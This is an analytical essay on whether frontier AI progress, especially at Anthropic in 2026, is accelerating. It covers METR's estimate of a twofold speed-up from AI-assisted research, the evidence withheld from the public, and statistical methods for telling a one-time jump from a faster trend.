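Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* raises the same concern about METR's time horizons, which do not account for the cost of completing a task. Ryan Greenblatt replied in Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* that rising costs per task are not necessarily a problem, because longer tasks also take people more work.

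Suppose a person charges $100 an hour and an AI completes a one-hour task for $5. If a new model completes a ten-hour task for $50, the cost has risen tenfold but is still 5% of the human cost. Developers could repeat that gain many times. If the ten-hour task instead costs $500, the AI's cost has risen from 5% to 50% of the human cost, and another tenfold rise in that percentage would make the AI five times as expensive as a person. Greenblatt would count only the $500 case as a gain from heavier use of computation.

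Greenblatt suspects that most progress in 2025 was of the repeatable kind, with exceptions such as the gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad. But his charts use invented data, so they cannot show how common each kind was. A direct test would check whether the cost per task has doubled faster than the time horizon. Greenblatt noted in a comment on the essay that METR's cost curves are a poor basis for this test because they show what an agent achieves if someone cuts it off early. An agent that plans for a small budget could do better.

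### Evidence from 2026

The extra cost of long answers has been falling quickly. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given capability drops roughly five- to tenfold a year. On FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens (pieces of text) to score 27% in April 2025. GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December, at around a third of the cost. This trend may be exaggerated, since small models trained on a larger model's output do especially well on benchmarks.

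Epoch AI also doubts Ord's figure for reinforcement learning, because OpenAI's charts have few data points and no numbers on the compute axis. Better methods can also make this training more efficient. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments that took more than 400,000 hours of chip time. Epoch AI interprets the results as showing that one method gained more than twice as much as another from the same proportional increase in compute. But the experiments were much smaller than o1's training.

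Progress on the ECI had not slowed by September 2026, almost a year after Ord's essays. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports a score of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra that month, 16 points above GPT-5 from August 2025. The gain is a little over 14 points a year, close to the rate between o1-mini and GPT-5. This is evidence against an early end to the fast pace. However, Ord had allowed for one more large step in reinforcement learning, and other inputs may have made up for weaker returns.

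One of those inputs could be better data. Anson Ho noted in February 2026 that capabilities had improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, a pattern that scale-dependent algorithms do not easily explain. Another is AI assistance in research, which METR connects with Anthropic's faster progress in 2026. Epoch AI found signs of such assistance at OpenAI, where contributors to the coding tool Codex completed very demanding tasks on about 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2% a year earlier.

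AI assistance might speed up progress for longer than a one-time gain would, because better models can help build better ones. Whether that loop strengthens or fades depends on how much research each improvement takes. In the usual model, doubling all the research done so far multiplies algorithmic efficiency by $2^r$. If AI did all the research, progress would accelerate for $r$ above 1 and slow for $r$ below 1. Published estimates of $r$ fall on both sides of 1. Ho thinks a runaway loop is less likely if algorithmic gains depend on scale, because each round would then need more training compute.

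### What a temporary speed-up leaves behind

The lasting gain from a temporary speed-up can be large. Suppose time horizons double every 3.5 months for two years and then go back to doubling every seven months. After two years, the horizon is longer than it would have been at the old rate by a factor of

$$\frac{2^{24/3.5}}{2^{24/7}} = 2^{24/7} \approx 10.8$$

The table follows a model that starts with a one-hour horizon.

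| Year | Old rate throughout | Two fast years, then the old rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 1 hour | 1 |
| 1 | 3.3 hours | 10.8 hours | 3.3 |
| 2 | 10.8 hours | 116 hours | 10.8 |
| 3 | 35 hours | 380 hours | 10.8 |
| 4 | 116 hours | 1,250 hours | 10.8 |

The speed-up brings every later milestone forward by two years. If part of the gain came from longer answers, users keep that part only while someone pays for the extra computation. But if prices fall at the rate Epoch AI estimates, an answer that costs 30 times as much as before would return to its original price in about one and a half to two years.

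## Anthropic's models in 2026: a single jump or a faster trend

If AI assistance is speeding up AI research, the effect should appear early at Anthropic, which uses it heavily. Anthropic's score on its own index, the AECI, jumped in April 2026. For several months, outsiders could reasonably treat this as a one-time gain from an unusually large model. By November, results from unreleased models had made a lasting increase in the growth rate more likely. The size and cause of any such increase are much less certain, because Anthropic has kept most of the evidence private.

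### The jump in April

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but limited access to selected organisations because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. In the system card, the technical report that accompanies a model, Anthropic introduced the AECI, which it calculated by fitting Epoch AI's formula to about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. Only a few models and benchmarks link the public and internal results, so AECI scores are not directly comparable with public ECI scores.

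Anthropic then tested for a speed-up. It took the best score for each of its models, dropped any model that had not beaten its predecessors, and fitted one line segment before a breakpoint and another after it. The slope ratio is the growth rate after the breakpoint divided by the rate before it. Anthropic tried three breakpoints, two of which appear in the table.

| Breakpoint | Growth before, points per year | Growth after, points per year | Slope ratio |
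|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

Moving the breakpoint from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 hardly changes the earlier growth rate but more than doubles the later one. With the break at Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview is the only later model, so the second line must rise steeply enough to cover that model's whole lead over the old trend in 61 days. With the break at Opus 4.5, the rise is spread across 134 days, and the line must also pass close to Opus 4.6.

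Figures that Anthropic published nine days later show how large this effect is. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above a trend of 13.6 points a year. If the line starts at Opus 4.6, gaining those extra points in 61 days adds about 35 points a year to the slope, making it 3.6 times the old one. If the line starts at Opus 4.5 instead, and Opus 4.6 was exactly on the old trend, the best fit adds only 12 points a year, making the slope 1.9 times the old one.

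A short second line also magnifies errors in individual scores. If Mythos Preview's score were three points too high, the error would add 18 points a year to the slope after Opus 4.6, which is more than the old growth rate, but only about six points a year to the slope after Opus 4.5.

To estimate error bars, Anthropic refitted the index 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks. The error bars for Mythos Preview were large because few of the benchmarks were hard enough to measure it well. Anthropic also repeated the fit for each past release date, using only the data available then, to check whether every new model had looked like a break from the trend when it came out. But one model above the trend is not enough to predict how the next will perform, and Anthropic said it did not know whether the faster growth would continue.

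### What might have caused it

Anthropic concluded that AI assistance was not the main cause. Employees who had worked on the advances behind Mythos Preview said that AI had not helped significantly. Anthropic did not reveal what the advances were. Some employees had claimed early on that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions by itself, but the contributions turned out to be smaller than they first seemed, or different in kind.

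Staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. Anthropic argued that this was far too little to double the overall pace of progress, because researchers still need computing power to test promising ideas at scale. It estimated that doubling the pace would take roughly ten times the reported gain.

In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated research and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. METR criticised the staff survey's small sample and wording, and its own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions.

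Todd discussed several other explanations that spring, and they made different predictions about later models:

| Explanation | Prediction for later models |
|---|---|
| Lucky result | They return to the old trend |
| Catching up with rivals | Growth slows to the rivals' pace once Anthropic draws level |
| Unusually large training run | They keep the gain but grow at the old rate |
| Better general skills at long computer tasks | Growth on such tasks keeps speeding up |
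| AI-assisted research | Growth stays high, and may rise further |

Todd thought luck, catching up and a large training run were the most plausible explanations. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use as earlier models, which suggested that it was about five times as large. A company can make such a large increase in size once, but it can't afford to repeat it every few months.

The mix of benchmarks probably also mattered. Todd's best guess was that the AECI gives more weight to programming and long computer tasks, while the public index depends more on mathematics at the top end. Outsiders who converted Mythos Preview's AECI score to the public scale got about 161, close to the existing trend. That figure may be slightly too high, because Anthropic had apparently set its scale with a newer version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet than the one Epoch AI uses.

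### The next released models

Claude Opus 4.7 came out nine days after the Mythos Preview announcement and scored close to the old trend. In the Opus 4.7 system card, Anthropic fitted a line through the eight frontier models up to Opus 4.6. Opus 4.7 was 1.0 point above the line, within the usual error, while Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it. At the old growth rate, a gain of 5.8 points would take about five months.

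The newsletter writer thezvi, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, took this as evidence that Mythos Preview's size caused its jump. If a general improvement in Anthropic's methods had caused it, Opus 4.7 should have benefited too, unless those methods work only in very large models or arrived too late for it. The result is little evidence of whether Mythos Preview would later speed up research, because nine days gave it very little time to help. Anthropic had used Mythos Preview internally before then, but probably not for long enough to change a model that was almost finished.

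Opus 4.7 did not affect the slope ratio, because it scored lower than Mythos Preview and so did not enter the frontier series. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, dated 28 May, that model did not advance the company's frontier either. In July, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 5 was not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, released in June, and did not cross the company's threshold for a dramatic speed-up caused by AI. In the months after April, Anthropic therefore released several models but added very few points to the frontier series.

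The public index showed no sign of a new trend either. Even with Fable 5's record in June, it stayed on the straight line that Epoch AI had drawn through the record scores since September 2024. This was consistent with Anthropic partly catching up, since a company can improve faster while it catches up with its rivals, even if the industry's best score rises at its usual pace.

Anthropic's estimates in the autumn made a single jump less likely. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic estimated the speed-up at 1.5 times or more in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 and at about 1.7 times in the card for Claude Haiku 5.5. But someone looking only at released models could still see one step at Mythos Preview, with roughly the old growth rate before and after it.

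### METR's assessment

METR worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published its findings on 5 November. Anthropic gave METR scores for unreleased models and data on training compute, algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, code output and spending on AI agents. METR also interviewed about 15 employees and worked closely with two Anthropic researchers who specialise in measuring the speed-up. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

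On the AECI, METR estimated a 1.9-fold speed-up since October 2025 (95% interval: 1.5 to 2.8). Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that Anthropic's benchmark gains in the past year matched those from October 2023 to October 2025. Overall, most METR staff on the project thought that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. They limited this judgement to well-specified tasks.

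Rodriguez reports in *AI is now building AI twice as fast* that the estimate of about twofold stayed fairly stable when METR changed its statistical methods, used different benchmarks or left out some models. These checks make it unlikely that one benchmark or one model produced the result, but they aren't independent confirmations because they all use overlapping data from the same company over the same year.

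### Three unreleased models

The main new evidence came from three models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express reports that METR called them Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and that their training ended in July, August to September, and September to October, respectively. All three scored higher than any public Anthropic model. Infobae explains that including them raised the estimate from the 1.7 in the Haiku 5.5 system card to 1.9.

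As a rough calculation, suppose Mythos Preview's 5.8-point lead over the old trend had been the only change, and growth had otherwise continued at 13.6 points a year. Spread over the year from October 2025 to October 2026, that lead would have raised the average growth rate by 43%. A line fitted through models from the whole year would be a little steeper, at around 1.5 times the old rate, which is the very bottom of METR's interval. To reach METR's best estimate of 1.9 times, Anthropic's best model would have had to be about 12 points above the old trend by October, twice Mythos Preview's lead in April.

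In April, it would have been almost impossible to tell a single jump from a faster trend. If growth had risen to 1.9 times the old rate at the start of October 2025, Mythos Preview should have been 6.3 points above the old trend, and Anthropic measured 5.8. A single jump of that size would have produced the same result, so only results from later models could distinguish the two.

Toby Ord accepts that the trend has become faster but thinks the speed-up is smaller. According to Rodriguez, Ord argues that Mythos came from a much bigger training run, and that such runs usually bring a one-time gain. Once Ord allowed for a jump, growth was only about 1.4 times as fast as before. This reading can explain nearly the same total gain. Over a year, the score would rise by about 26 points at 1.9 times the old rate, or by 19 points at 1.4 times, and the seven-point difference is close to Mythos Preview's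 lead over the trend.

Ord's reading matters most for forecasts. If the jump does not repeat, growth at 1.4 times the old rate would add 19 points in the following year, compared with 26 at METR's rate. Several more frontier models would help settle the question, unless they also come from unusually large training runs.

A chart that mixes released and unreleased models also needs consistent dates, because a developer may finish a model months before releasing it. If an analyst dated older models by release and the latest ones by the end of training, the recent line would be too steep. Dating the latest model two months later, for example, would spread a year's gain over fourteen months and lower a ratio of 1.9 to about 1.6.

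### How unusual the old growth rate was

An unusually low baseline could also explain part of the ratio. METR says Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025, which it used as the baseline, may have been slower than normal. If the company's normal rate was 20% higher, a ratio of 1.9 would fall to about 1.6.

Rodriguez reports that Anthropic's speed-up looks smaller when its models are compared with its rivals' models than with its own earlier ones. METR suggested that Anthropic might have been catching up, or that it might have tuned its models less closely to the tests than its rivals had. If Anthropic was catching up, part of the speed-up should end once it has drawn level. If its rivals tuned their models more closely to the tests, comparing companies would understate Anthropic's real progress.

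The economist Karthik Tadepalli checked the comparison with public data, expecting to find fault with METR's result, but found it convincing. The check is useful support because METR's analysis relies on a private index, though public data can't include the unreleased models.

The AECI mostly measures tasks whose results are easy to check, so it may exaggerate progress on real research. METR also saw signs that benchmarks may understate progress. Scores on mathematics benchmarks have not risen much faster than before, even though AI systems have recently begun to solve famous open problems. According to uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German reprint of METR's summary, METR also found that some growth rates had risen further in recent months. If so, an average over the whole year would understate the growth rate in October.

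### Why METR credits AI assistance

METR was confident that training compute had not caused the speed-up. Anthropic's training compute was growing, but it had also been growing during the slower period. Compute could have raised the pace of progress only by growing faster than before, and METR had data on training compute in many areas to check this. A large enough increase would have been easy to notice. If compute grows fivefold a year and algorithms improve threefold, as in the earlier example of effective compute, compute growth would have to reach about 57-fold a year to raise progress to 1.9 times the old rate on its own.

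This finding does not contradict Ord's point about Mythos. A company can keep its average growth in compute steady over several years and still put an unusually large share of its compute into one run. The gain from that run would appear as a jump.

METR's best guess was that about 80% of the speed-up in October 2026 came from AI. Anthropic's models were improving at 1.9 times the old rate, so AI would account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9. Without it, the rate would have been about 1.2 times the old one. METR stressed that the 80% figure was very uncertain and that other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. Rodriguez says that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the speed-up, but that METR did not think they could explain why it had lasted.

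The timing fits this account, since growth rose in about October 2025, when Claude was becoming able to write code by itself for hours at a time. But this is weak evidence, because many other things also changed at Anthropic that autumn. Staff gave more direct evidence, saying that AI let them try many more ideas. According to Anthropic's figures, the share of the company's research work that Claude did from start to finish, under human supervision, rose from almost none early in 2026 to about a quarter by August. METR found that most of the benefit still came from assisting researchers.

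In informal polls in October, staff using the best internal model reported being, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. They had reported half that figure a few months earlier, with Claude Mythos 5. METR considered the answers very weak evidence, because people gave them quickly and one person's gain does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

Published estimates of that second step differ widely. One simple assumption is that

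$$\text{pace of progress} = (\text{productivity})^{e}$$

Anthropic claimed in April that progress would double with a fortyfold gain in productivity, ten times the gain it reported, which gives an exponent $e$ of about 0.19. Todd thought that a 1.6-fold gain would speed up progress 1.2-fold, which gives 0.39. He also cited Ryan Greenblatt's estimate that the real gain in April was 1.6-fold, or 40% of the fourfold gain staff had reported. The last row of the table likewise uses 40% of the October figure.

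| Productivity compared with no AI | Pace of progress, $e = 0.19$ | Pace of progress, $e = 0.39$ |
|---|---|---|
| 4×, reported in April | 1.3× | 1.7× |
| 12×, reported in October | 1.6× | 2.6× |
| 4.8×, October figure after the discount | 1.3× | 1.8× |

The polls are compatible with a large effect but are far too imprecise to confirm it. The table also compares the pace with that of a company that uses no AI, while METR's 1.9 compares it with a period when Anthropic already used some, so the effect since October 2025 would be smaller than the table suggests.

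Kwa (2026) tried to avoid surveys by using the amount of code that Anthropic's contributors produce. In the second quarter of 2026, they merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Assuming the code was as good and concise as before, Kwa concluded that AI coding tools alone had more than doubled researchers' output.

A simple model that gives code and other work fixed weights in research output shows how this could work. If code has a weight of one third, eight times as much code doubles the output, since $8^{1/3} = 2$. If its weight is only one fifth, output rises by about half. AI also makes it easy to write long or unnecessary code, so an eightfold increase may overstate the growth in useful code. Kwa stressed that others at METR disagreed with the conclusion. Like the surveys, this estimate covers researchers' work and leaves out how compute limits overall progress.

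### What outsiders cannot check

METR's full report was about 100 pages long. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from it, and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its overall conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made cuts, and say which conclusions depended on the missing material.

As a result, outsiders cannot check the main reasons for the 80% estimate or the analysis of what might slow progress. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that the cuts also kept METR from giving more detailed estimates of the speed-up. METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. Publishing everything might not have settled the matter, because researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to interpret much of the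 evidence.

In a statement that ETV Bharat reprinted, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check. McCandlish argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would hurt the company commercially and help other developers go faster, increasing the risks that worried METR. That is a plausible reason to withhold technical methods. It is less clearly a reason to withhold every summary figure, such as the growth rate of training compute, though even that could help a competitor.

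The cuts also affect the argument with Ord. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris agreed that the AECI scores alone were consistent with Ord's reading, but replied that they were not METR's main evidence, just the part that Anthropic had allowed it to publish. METR says that the unpublished evidence made it take a twofold speed-up more seriously. Its judgement deserves some weight, especially since many of its staff had not expected a large speed-up and it takes no payment from AI companies, though they give it free access to their models. But critics can test only the published evidence, which fits both readings.

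### Whether the speed-up will feed on itself

A lasting increase in the growth rate would not by itself show that AI progress has become self-reinforcing. If AI makes research faster by a fixed amount, growth settles at a higher rate. In a self-reinforcing loop, each new model speeds up research by more than the previous one did, so the growth rate keeps rising.

The published estimates of Anthropic's speed-up rose from at least 1.5 to 1.7 and then 1.9 within a few months, but this doesn't establish such a loop. The first estimate was only a lower bound, the rise to 1.9 came from adding unreleased models, and all three cover overlapping periods. They could have risen in the same way if the growth rate had increased once, in late 2025, and then stayed constant.

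METR's inside view gave some reasons to expect further acceleration. It found no significant limits on algorithms, compute or data that would stop progress in the following 12 months, and it saw early signs that AI would soon make more research contributions by itself. But METR was not confident, because its understanding of these limits had changed several times during the assessment. Before seeing the internal evidence, METR had thought a marked speed-up would be surprising, because returns to research tend to diminish and progress depends on growing compute. Those reasons still apply, though they proved weaker over the past year than METR expected.

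The AI Futures Project, which published the forecast scenario *AI 2027*, gave more weight to the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. In the project's update after METR's report, quoted by thezvi, Eli Lifland moved his median date for an AI that could take over AI research from about 2030 to 2027. All of the project's forecasters now thought such a system would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Based on METR's figures, the speed-up due to AI was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

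METR's report was the main reason for this change, so the forecast shares many of the report's uncertainties. The forecast also assumes that AI assistance will keep improving quickly enough to overcome shortages of compute and good research ideas. One year of faster growth is only weak evidence for that assumption. thezvi also expects very rapid progress but puts the chance of an AI that can take over AI research in 2027 at somewhat under half.

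### Anthropic's own threshold

The size of the speed-up matters to Anthropic because its safety policy sets a threshold for when AI lets the company make two years of progress in one. Once its models reach that threshold, Anthropic is supposed to have stronger protection against theft and closer monitoring of its AI development.

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's private numbers. That figure narrowly supports the public statement, but METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" (KSL). METR's interval is too wide to distinguish 1.97 from 2. A company could also double its pace without crossing the threshold if part of the increase came from something other than AI.

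After reading the report and the policy, Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. McCandlish promised the company's own analysis within weeks. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic has since said in a filing for its share offering that it has crossed the threshold, based on both its current pace and what it expects from its next models. Anthropic did not describe the implications, saying only that it was evaluating them.

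## How much a few frontier developers can reveal

In April 2026, Anthropic estimated its new rate of capability growth from three models released within 134 days. Even METR, which had access to unreleased models, had only about a year of recent scores. Other frontier developers release models at a similar pace. Whether so few scores are enough to distinguish a lasting change from a temporary swing or a one-time jump depends more on how the trend behaves than on the number of models.

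### If the trend is a straight line

Suppose that the trend is exactly straight and that each model's score misses it by an independent random error with standard deviation $\sigma$. An analyst fits a line to $m$ models, spaced evenly over the $T$ years from the first to the last. The standard error of the slope is then

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\dfrac{T^2\,m(m+1)}{12(m-1)}}}$$

With $\sigma$ at 2 index points, six models over a year give a standard error of 2.4 points a year. Six models over half a year give 4.8, because the same errors tilt a shorter line twice as much. Twelve models over a full year would reduce the standard error only to 1.8. So even in this favourable case, the length of the period matters more than the number of releases.

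A $\sigma$ of 2 is slightly cautious. Epoch AI's 90% intervals for the ECI scores of o1-mini, o1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 correspond to standard errors of about 0.9 to 1.5 points, but models also differ in how well they happen to suit the benchmarks. The newest models are not necessarily the hardest to measure. In *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which builds its own capability scale from public test results, the typical standard error fell from 0.187 in the least capable fifth of models to 0.084 in the most capable fifth, because testers run the best models on more benchmarks. The paper had expected the best models' scores to be the least precise, since those models are close to the ceiling on many tests.

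### If the trend takes permanent steps

The drifting-trend model gives a less comfortable answer. Suppose the level of the trend takes random steps and keeps them, as when a developer finds an unusually good method or a big training run disappoints. If a year's steps have a standard deviation of $s$ points, the steps over $T$ years have a standard deviation of $s\sqrt{T}$. They throw off the average slope by

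$$\frac{s\sqrt{T}}{T} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{T}}$$

This formula doesn't include the number of models. More releases show the trend's path in finer detail, but only more years of data can show how much of that path was luck.

The size of the steps is hard to estimate. The ECI record passed from o1-mini to o1, then Gemini 2.5 Pro, then o3. The three gains differed from steady growth of 14 points a year by +2.3, −2.0 and +1.8 points. Measurement error alone would typically produce differences of about 1.7 points. If permanent steps caused the rest, $s$ is about 2.7 points. But if all four scores were as uncertain as o1-mini's, measurement error would account for all of the differences and the estimate would be zero, an example of the pile-up problem from the GDP literature.

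A single developer's steps may be larger than those in the record of the whole field. Mythos Preview came out 61 days after Opus 4.6 and was 5.8 points above Anthropic's old trend. Ignoring measurement error, a jump that large would practically never happen if $s$ were 3, but would happen every four or five years if $s$ were 8.

Suppose progress speeds up from 15 to 29 points a year, roughly what Anthropic estimated in April, and the old rate is based on eight models over two years. The table gives 95% intervals for the 14-point increase. Every column includes measurement error of 2 points.

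| Models after the change | Straight line | Steps of 3 points a year | Steps of 8 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six over a year | 9 to 19 | 5 to 23 | −6 to 34 |
| Six over half a year | 4 to 24 | 1 to 27 | −13 to 41 |
| Three over 134 days | −1 to 29 | −5 to 33 | −18 to 46 |

The bottom row is close to Anthropic's situation in April, and all three of its intervals include zero. A full year of data is enough to exclude zero if the trend is straight or takes small steps, but not if the steps are large. With large steps, testing 24 models in that year instead of six would move each end of the interval by less than half a point, and the faster growth would have to last about 3.6 years before the interval excluded zero. All of these intervals are somewhat too narrow because they are calculated as if the analyst knew the date of the change beforehand.

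If permanent steps caused the gain, the developer keeps it, but it is still unknown whether to expect 15 points or 29 the following year.

### Twelve models that count as five

These calculations also assume that the models' errors are independent, which they aren't, because frontier developers use many of the same methods. Ho and colleagues point out that, through late 2025, every model that raised the record after October 2024 was a reasoning model. Anthropic and Google DeepMind had reasoning models within seven months of OpenAI's first. When a chart shows several developers speeding up together, the cause may therefore be a single invention that they all adopted.

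Developers also train some models on the outputs of others, which is called distillation. Ho and colleagues think o3 may have been partly distilled from GPT-4.5, but developers often don't disclose distillation, so an analyst can't simply exclude the distilled models.

Statisticians express the loss as an effective sample size, the number of independent observations that would be equally informative. If $n$ models come in groups of $k$, and the errors within a group have a correlation of $\rho$, it is

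$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

Suppose four batches of three models come out at equal intervals over a year, and rivals copy one another so quickly that errors within a batch have a correlation of 0.7. The twelve models then count as five independent ones. The standard error of the slope is 2.4 points a year instead of 1.5, no better than for six independent models. Adding developers to each batch cannot raise the effective number of models above 5.7.

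Errors shared by models released around the same time can bend the trend line. An error that affects every model equally does much less harm because it leaves the slope unchanged.

A developer that waits until its model beats a rival's will release the model quickly if its score is lucky and hold it back if the score is unlucky, so the release date is related to the error in the score. A frontier series is also biased upward because it takes the highest score, and the bias grows with the number of close competitors. With a $\sigma$ of 2, the higher score of two equally good models is on average 1.1 points above their true level. With six such models, the highest score is on average 2.5 points above it. If the number of close competitors rose from two to six within a year, the record would rise by about 1.4 points without any progress.

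Unreleased models fill some of these gaps, and old ones can be especially useful. The Indian Express reports that METR's data on Anthropic included an unreleased model from 2022. If a model like that came a year and a half before the eight models in the example above, adding its score would cut the standard error of the old growth rate from 1.1 points a year to about 0.7. This helps only if growth was the same that far back.

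### An alarm tested on simulated data

Ho and colleagues simulated data in which they knew the true trend. Nobody knows the true trend in real data, so real data can't show how often a method finds an acceleration that isn't there. The simulated models improved by 0.55 capability units a year until a set date, such as the start of 2027, and then two, four or eight times as fast. The difficulty of new benchmarks kept rising at the old rate. The researchers scored each model on a random quarter of the benchmarks and discarded scores very close to 0% or 100%.

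Ho and colleagues then estimated the models' capabilities from these scores and searched the frontier series for a break, using the method that had dated the real one to April 2024. The method needed two to three months to detect a doubling in the pace of progress when noise was moderate and all models sped up. Detecting larger accelerations took only slightly less time. Noise mattered far more, since an eightfold increase made detection take about four times as long. Detection was 27% faster when every model sped up than when only a quarter did. They give no percentage for how often the method missed a real acceleration.

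The false-alarm rate averaged 38% and ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on the noise and the length of the series. If an analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that progress has doubled, an alarm should raise that chance only to about 23%, even if the alarm never misses a real doubling. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate further, and suggest that established methods for monitoring data as they arrive might do better.

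The alarm would work less well with data from a single developer. The simulations assumed 40 to 120 models a year with independent errors, which were about 1.2 ECI points in Ho and colleagues' example. Detection took two to three months, and a developer that releases six models a year would add only one or two in that time.

### Searching for a break date

Ordinary significance tests don't account for the search for a break date, which was Christiano's objection to the 1973 break in US output. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) shows how much difference a correction can make. Its benchmark measures how well a model designs experiments in AI research and interprets the results. On each of eight tasks, the model proposes experiments, and a separate coding agent, the same in every run, carries them out within 40 hours of computing on one chip.

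Jaffe and Sherburn score the results in two ways. The compute multiplier compares how much computing a model and the best human expert need to reach the same result, so a model that needs 10 hours when the expert needs 20 has a multiplier of 2. The performance multiplier compares their final results, regardless of how much computing they used.

To look for a break, Jaffe and Sherburn used a Chow test, which compares one straight line through all the data with two separate lines, before and after a given date. For $n$ models, the test statistic is

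$$F = \frac{(\text{RSS}_1 - \text{RSS}_2)/2}{\text{RSS}_2/(n-4)}$$

Here $\text{RSS}_1$ is the sum of squared distances from the single line and $\text{RSS}_2$ is the sum for the two lines. A large $F$ means the second line improves the fit by more than its extra parameters would by chance. The data contain 17 frontier models, all from OpenAI or Anthropic. With at least three models on each side, there are 12 possible break dates. Jaffe and Sherburn calculated $F$ for each and kept the largest.

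The largest of 12 values tends to be high even in a series without a break. To correct for this, Jaffe and Sherburn created 3,000 artificial series by adding randomly drawn residuals to the single straight line. They ran the whole search on each series and counted how often its largest $F$ was at least as large as the one from the real data. The middle column of the table shows the p-value from a standard $F$ test, which would be correct only if they had chosen the date in advance.

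| Series | Largest $F$ | p-value with the date chosen in advance | p-value after the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute multiplier, by release date | 26.5 | 0.00003 | below 0.001 |
| Compute multiplier, by ECI score | 14.5 | 0.0005 | 0.003 |
| Performance multiplier, by release date | 7.2 | 0.008 | 0.12 |

The correction changes the conclusion in the bottom row. Someone who saw a bend in the performance multiplier in December 2025 and tested only that date would report a highly significant break. But about one in eight of the artificial series, which had no break, showed an apparent break just as strong.

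The evidence for a break in the compute multiplier remains strong after the correction. The break falls on 11 December 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5.2. Before then the multiplier doubled every 14 months, and afterwards every 3.0 months, with a 95% interval of 1.7 to 5.0 months. That interval accounts for uncertainty about the date, because Jaffe and Sherburn searched for the break again in each of 1,000 random redraws of their tasks and runs. The break fell on the same day in only 48% of the redraws, though in most of the others it fell on the release of a model from around the same time.

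This result rejects a straight line with independent errors, but it doesn't reject a drifting trend. Drawing the residuals at random removes any tendency for one good model to follow another, so the artificial series contain no permanent steps. A drifting series would produce a large $F$ more often than these artificial series do. The residuals from the single line were negative in the middle of the period and positive at both ends, a pattern that gradual acceleration would also produce.

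Only one of the two measures shows a break, even though both come from the same runs. This is probably because scores rise slowly late in a run, so a small advantage in quality can save many hours. Between Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5.5, the performance multiplier rose by about 13%, from 1.01 to 1.14, while the compute multiplier rose from 0.84 to 2.30. Here too, whether progress looks steady depends on the scale. The non-significant result is also weak evidence of a constant pace, since a moderate change could easily go undetected in a sample of 17 models.

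### What could help

One way to get more data is to pool developers in a hierarchical model. The model gives every developer its own growth rate but assumes that these rates scatter around a common average with a standard deviation of $\omega$. It pulls each developer's estimate towards the average, leaving it this share of its own distance from it:

$$\frac{\omega^2}{\omega^2 + \text{SE}^2}$$

Suppose the average is 15 points a year, and one developer's six models over half a year give an estimate of 29, with a standard error of 4.8. If $\omega$ is 4, the pooled estimate is 21. If $\omega$ is 10, it is 26. A handful of frontier developers provide little information about $\omega$, so the analyst largely has to choose it. Pooling also assumes that the developers are comparable. If AI assistance has sped up research at one company more than elsewhere, pooling will shrink the estimate of the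 effect that the analyst wants to measure.

METR's estimate of the speed-up depends heavily on the choice of analysis. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times across alternative analyses, and was 1.4 times when METR included models from all developers. The published interval of 1.5 to 2.8 therefore leaves out some of the uncertainty.

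Analysts can also use Bayesian statistics, with an informative prior on the drift. The analyst uses older or similar series to state in advance which step sizes are plausible, then updates those odds with the data. This keeps the estimate from collapsing to zero in a short series, but a year or two of scores can hardly correct a bad prior. In the comparison of 15 and 29 points, an analyst who was sure of 3-point steps would accept the speed-up after a year, while one who was sure of 8-point steps would not. It seems best to publish the result for several priors, so that readers can see which conclusions depend on the choice.

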